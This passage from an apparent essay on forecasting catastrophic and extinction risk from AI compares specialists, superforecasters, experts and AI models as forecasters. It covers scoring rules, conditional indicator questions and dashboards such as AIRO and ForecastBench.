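The specialists have scored better so far, because they gave lower probabilities and no such attack took place by 2022. But the two groups' estimates over 50 and 100 years are almost the same, so Tetlock and colleagues conclude that knowing who is more skilled doesn't help with the long-range question. Part of the agreement may come from an arithmetical slip. The specialists' 11% risk per 25 years compounds to about 37% over a century, close to their estimate of 40%. The other group's 18% compounds to about 55%, well above their estimate of 42%. If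 the other group had compounded the risk as the specialists roughly did, the two would still have disagreed about 2097.

The specialists' lead also depends on which events happened. Their average Brier penalty on nuclear war is 0.01, compared with 0.06 for the others. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the penalties would have been 0.85 for the specialists and 0.73 for the others. The paper recommends the log score for questions about such disasters.

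### Underestimating AI progress and underestimating AI risk

Forecasters kept underestimating AI progress after 2022. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

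| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
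| AI solves a major unsolved maths problem | About 2054 (AI researchers surveyed in December 2024) | Apparently in September 2026 |

Some of these forecasts come from LEAP, which pays for accuracy. Company leaders get no such payment and have commercial reasons to promise fast progress, yet they came closest. This is weaker evidence about incentives than it looks, because Todd chose the comparisons himself and the leaders mostly made statements too loose to score with a proper scoring rule. All the measures also reflect one surprise, the speed of AI progress, and people who always predict fast progress will look accurate whenever it happens.

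Some forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress, and LEAP's scenarios allow a rough check on how much that error could have lowered their estimates of its dangers. Assuming rapid progress raised the median expert's estimate of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 5% by 2050, and from 5% to 10% by 2100. If experts became certain of rapid progress and kept to these conditional estimates, their estimates of the risk would roughly double but remain far below the 50% that some insiders give.

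The XPT allows a similar check. Suppose an observer starts out trusting the experts' and the superforecasters' views of AI equally, then sees the four outcomes in the table of AI results. By Bayes' rule, the observer should shift trust between the groups in proportion to the probabilities each gave to those outcomes. If the four outcomes count as one surprise, the average probabilities favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1. If they count as independent, the ratio is about 65 to 1, which is surely too high. With equal weights, the two groups' median probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2100 average 1.7%. Weighting the experts by 2.5 to 1 raises the average to 2.3%, and weighting them by 65 to 1 raises it to 3%, the experts' own estimate.

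Both calculations assume that the forecasters are right about how dangerous rapid progress would be. But someone who underestimates AI because they expect things to stay roughly as they are may underestimate its dangers for the same reason. On the other hand, fast progress on benchmarks doesn't always have large effects on the world. Todd notes that most forecasters expected little impact on GDP and employment by now, and they were right.

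Governments may also react faster than forecasters expect. In LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count as a restriction on first release because the models were already out, but it's the sort of response that sceptics about extinction have in mind.

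### Questions that give early warning

General forecasting skill seems to be a poor guide to who is right about extinction, so researchers have looked for short-term questions more closely related to extinction risk. Such questions are hard to find, and Karger and colleagues list "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes" among the reasons ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk.

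In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find events that would change forecasts of AI extinction. Each person gave a probability of AI extinction by 2100, then named events that would change it a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases assuming an earlier event in the tree had happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 clearly defined questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event, and the probability of extinction if it did or didn't happen.

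The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster should expect their belief to change once they learn how the question resolves. A question scores low if the event would alarm everyone but almost certainly won't happen, or if it is likely but wouldn't change anyone's mind.

Here is how one update works, using a question from the study. It asks whether, by 2030, AI systems will do something like freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. The experts' average probability of extinction was 17%. Suppose, for illustration, that they think such an event has a 40% chance of happening by 2030 if AI is going to cause extinction this century, and a 10% chance if it isn't. The overall chance of the event is:

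0.17 × 0.4 + 0.83 × 0.1 ≈ 15%

Bayes' rule then gives the chance of extinction after the event has or hasn't happened:

If it happens: (0.17 × 0.4) / 0.151 ≈ 45%

If it doesn't: (0.17 × 0.6) / 0.849 ≈ 12%

A sceptic who starts at 0.1% and accepts the same 40% and 10% would move to only 0.4%. Both people have multiplied their odds by four, so their odds still differ by the same factor, but the gap in percentage points is much wider. An event brings two people's estimates closer together only if they disagree about how likely it is in each kind of future. That may be why the institute found so few questions that would close the gap in its longer debate between worried people and sceptics.

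McCaslin and colleagues compared some of their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. The most informative was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. It provided 6.3% of the maximum possible information, compared with 0.27% for a well-known bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test. Superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while experts also learned a lot from questions about whether developers had aligned advanced AI with human aims.

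The sample was small, and the superforecasters made their conditional forecasts quickly. An organiser can also reward accuracy only on questions that resolve, such as whether AI freezes people's assets by 2030, and nobody can ever score the claim that such an event is four times as likely in a world heading for extinction. Good indicator questions reduce the reliance on unscored judgment but don't eliminate it.

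Long-term forecasts are hard to check even when the harm is smaller, as with epidemics that people cause by accident or on purpose. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters about such epidemics. The median specialist gave a 0.3% yearly chance of one that kills 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several specified abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems. Researchers can check within months whether a model passes that test, but checking the 1.5% estimate would take far longer. Even if the true yearly risk were 1.5%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no such epidemic in 200 years.

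LEAP's question about smaller harms should resolve much sooner. It covers an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts put the probability at 62%, superforecasters at 70% and the public at 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035, so by their estimates there is about a one in three chance that the question will resolve within nine years. Almost everyone would survive to collect a reward, so the survival weight is close to 1.

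Superforecasters gave the smaller harm event a higher probability than experts did, although they gave much lower probabilities for catastrophe in the XPT. So they aren't simply reluctant to predict harm from AI. They doubt that the harm will grow to the scale of a catastrophe, and the smaller event would be only weak evidence that it will. Experts put the chance of the smaller event at 62% and the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. Any such catastrophe would also count as a harm event, so by Bayes' rule, a harm event should raise their 2% only to 0.02 / 0.62, or about 3.2%. The kind of event matters as well. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, and a fatal power failure caused by buggy software would be little evidence of whether an AI might try to seize power.

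### Forecasters that don't care about the money

AI systems can now forecast too, and they avoid some of the problems with rewards. A model has no use for $100 in 2100, whether or not anyone survives to pay it, so the money gives it no financial reason to skew its answer. Developers can instead apply a proper scoring rule by training a model to improve its score on questions that have already resolved.

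Every resolved question about human extinction has resolved "no", and no future training set can contain a "yes". A model that learned about extinction only from scores would therefore learn to report 0%, as would a money-minded person with a survival weight of zero. General-purpose models give higher figures, so they must be drawing on something besides scores, most likely the arguments and estimates in the human writing they learned from.

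In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by AI models. It reports the unweighted median forecast of the four models that score highest on an index of AI capabilities, with at most one from each model family. The first four were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Catastrophe here again means the deaths of at least 10% of the population.

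| Forecast in September 2026 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe with AI as the proximate cause | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

For 2050 and 2100, the AI figures are two to three times those of LEAP's experts. The models' forecasts for 2050 also range widely, from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). AIRO's headline figure is the median of four forecasts, which is the average of the middle two, so it could shift noticeably when a new model replaces an old one, even if nothing in the world has changed.

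AIRO also includes early indicators. Each model forecasts the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then forecasts the risk assuming that score is higher or lower than expected. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%.

The case for taking these numbers seriously rests on the models' record on ordinary questions, which has improved very quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems and superforecasters on questions about economic data, conflicts, markets and other subjects. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reports that superforecasters still led in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best language model (lower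 is better). By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one, from the company Cassi AI, had overtaken the superforecaster median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

That comparison isn't quite direct, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. Market questions also come with a price that a forecaster can copy. *The copier line* (2026) analyses more than 400,000 resolved forecasts on those questions to examine how far the scores reflect anything beyond the price.

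A contest between people and machines on the same new questions gave a similar result, though. In Metaculus' summer 2026 series, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026) reports that in August AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition, which was open to everyone. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

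It's much less clear that skill on short-term questions extends to predicting a catastrophe in 2050. ForecastBench ranks a system 50 days after it enters, so the evidence of parity comes from questions that resolve within weeks. Very small probabilities are even harder to check. AIRO's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe within 12 months is 0.01%, and testing it would require about 30,000 independent events.

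Agreement between forecasters is not enough to show that their long-term forecasts are accurate. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) asked two AI systems how likely it was that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. One gave 7% and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. They may agree because they are all right, or because they applied the same rules of thumb to the same websites.

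AI forecasters have known weaknesses on conditional questions and on questions about AI progress, and forecasts of AI risk involve both. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the institute tested models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement, and thought the models were still behind the best superforecasters. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, as everyone else has. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, that year. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September. If both groups learned caution from the same history, an ensemble of AI models will repeat the human error.

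The institute is working on a partial test of these doubts using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and play on as many times as they like to measure how often each outcome follows. With enough replays, they could check forecasts of 1% or 0.1%, for which records of real events are too short. Researchers would still need some reason to think that an AI that can predict the collapse of a simulated empire can also predict how AI will affect the real world.
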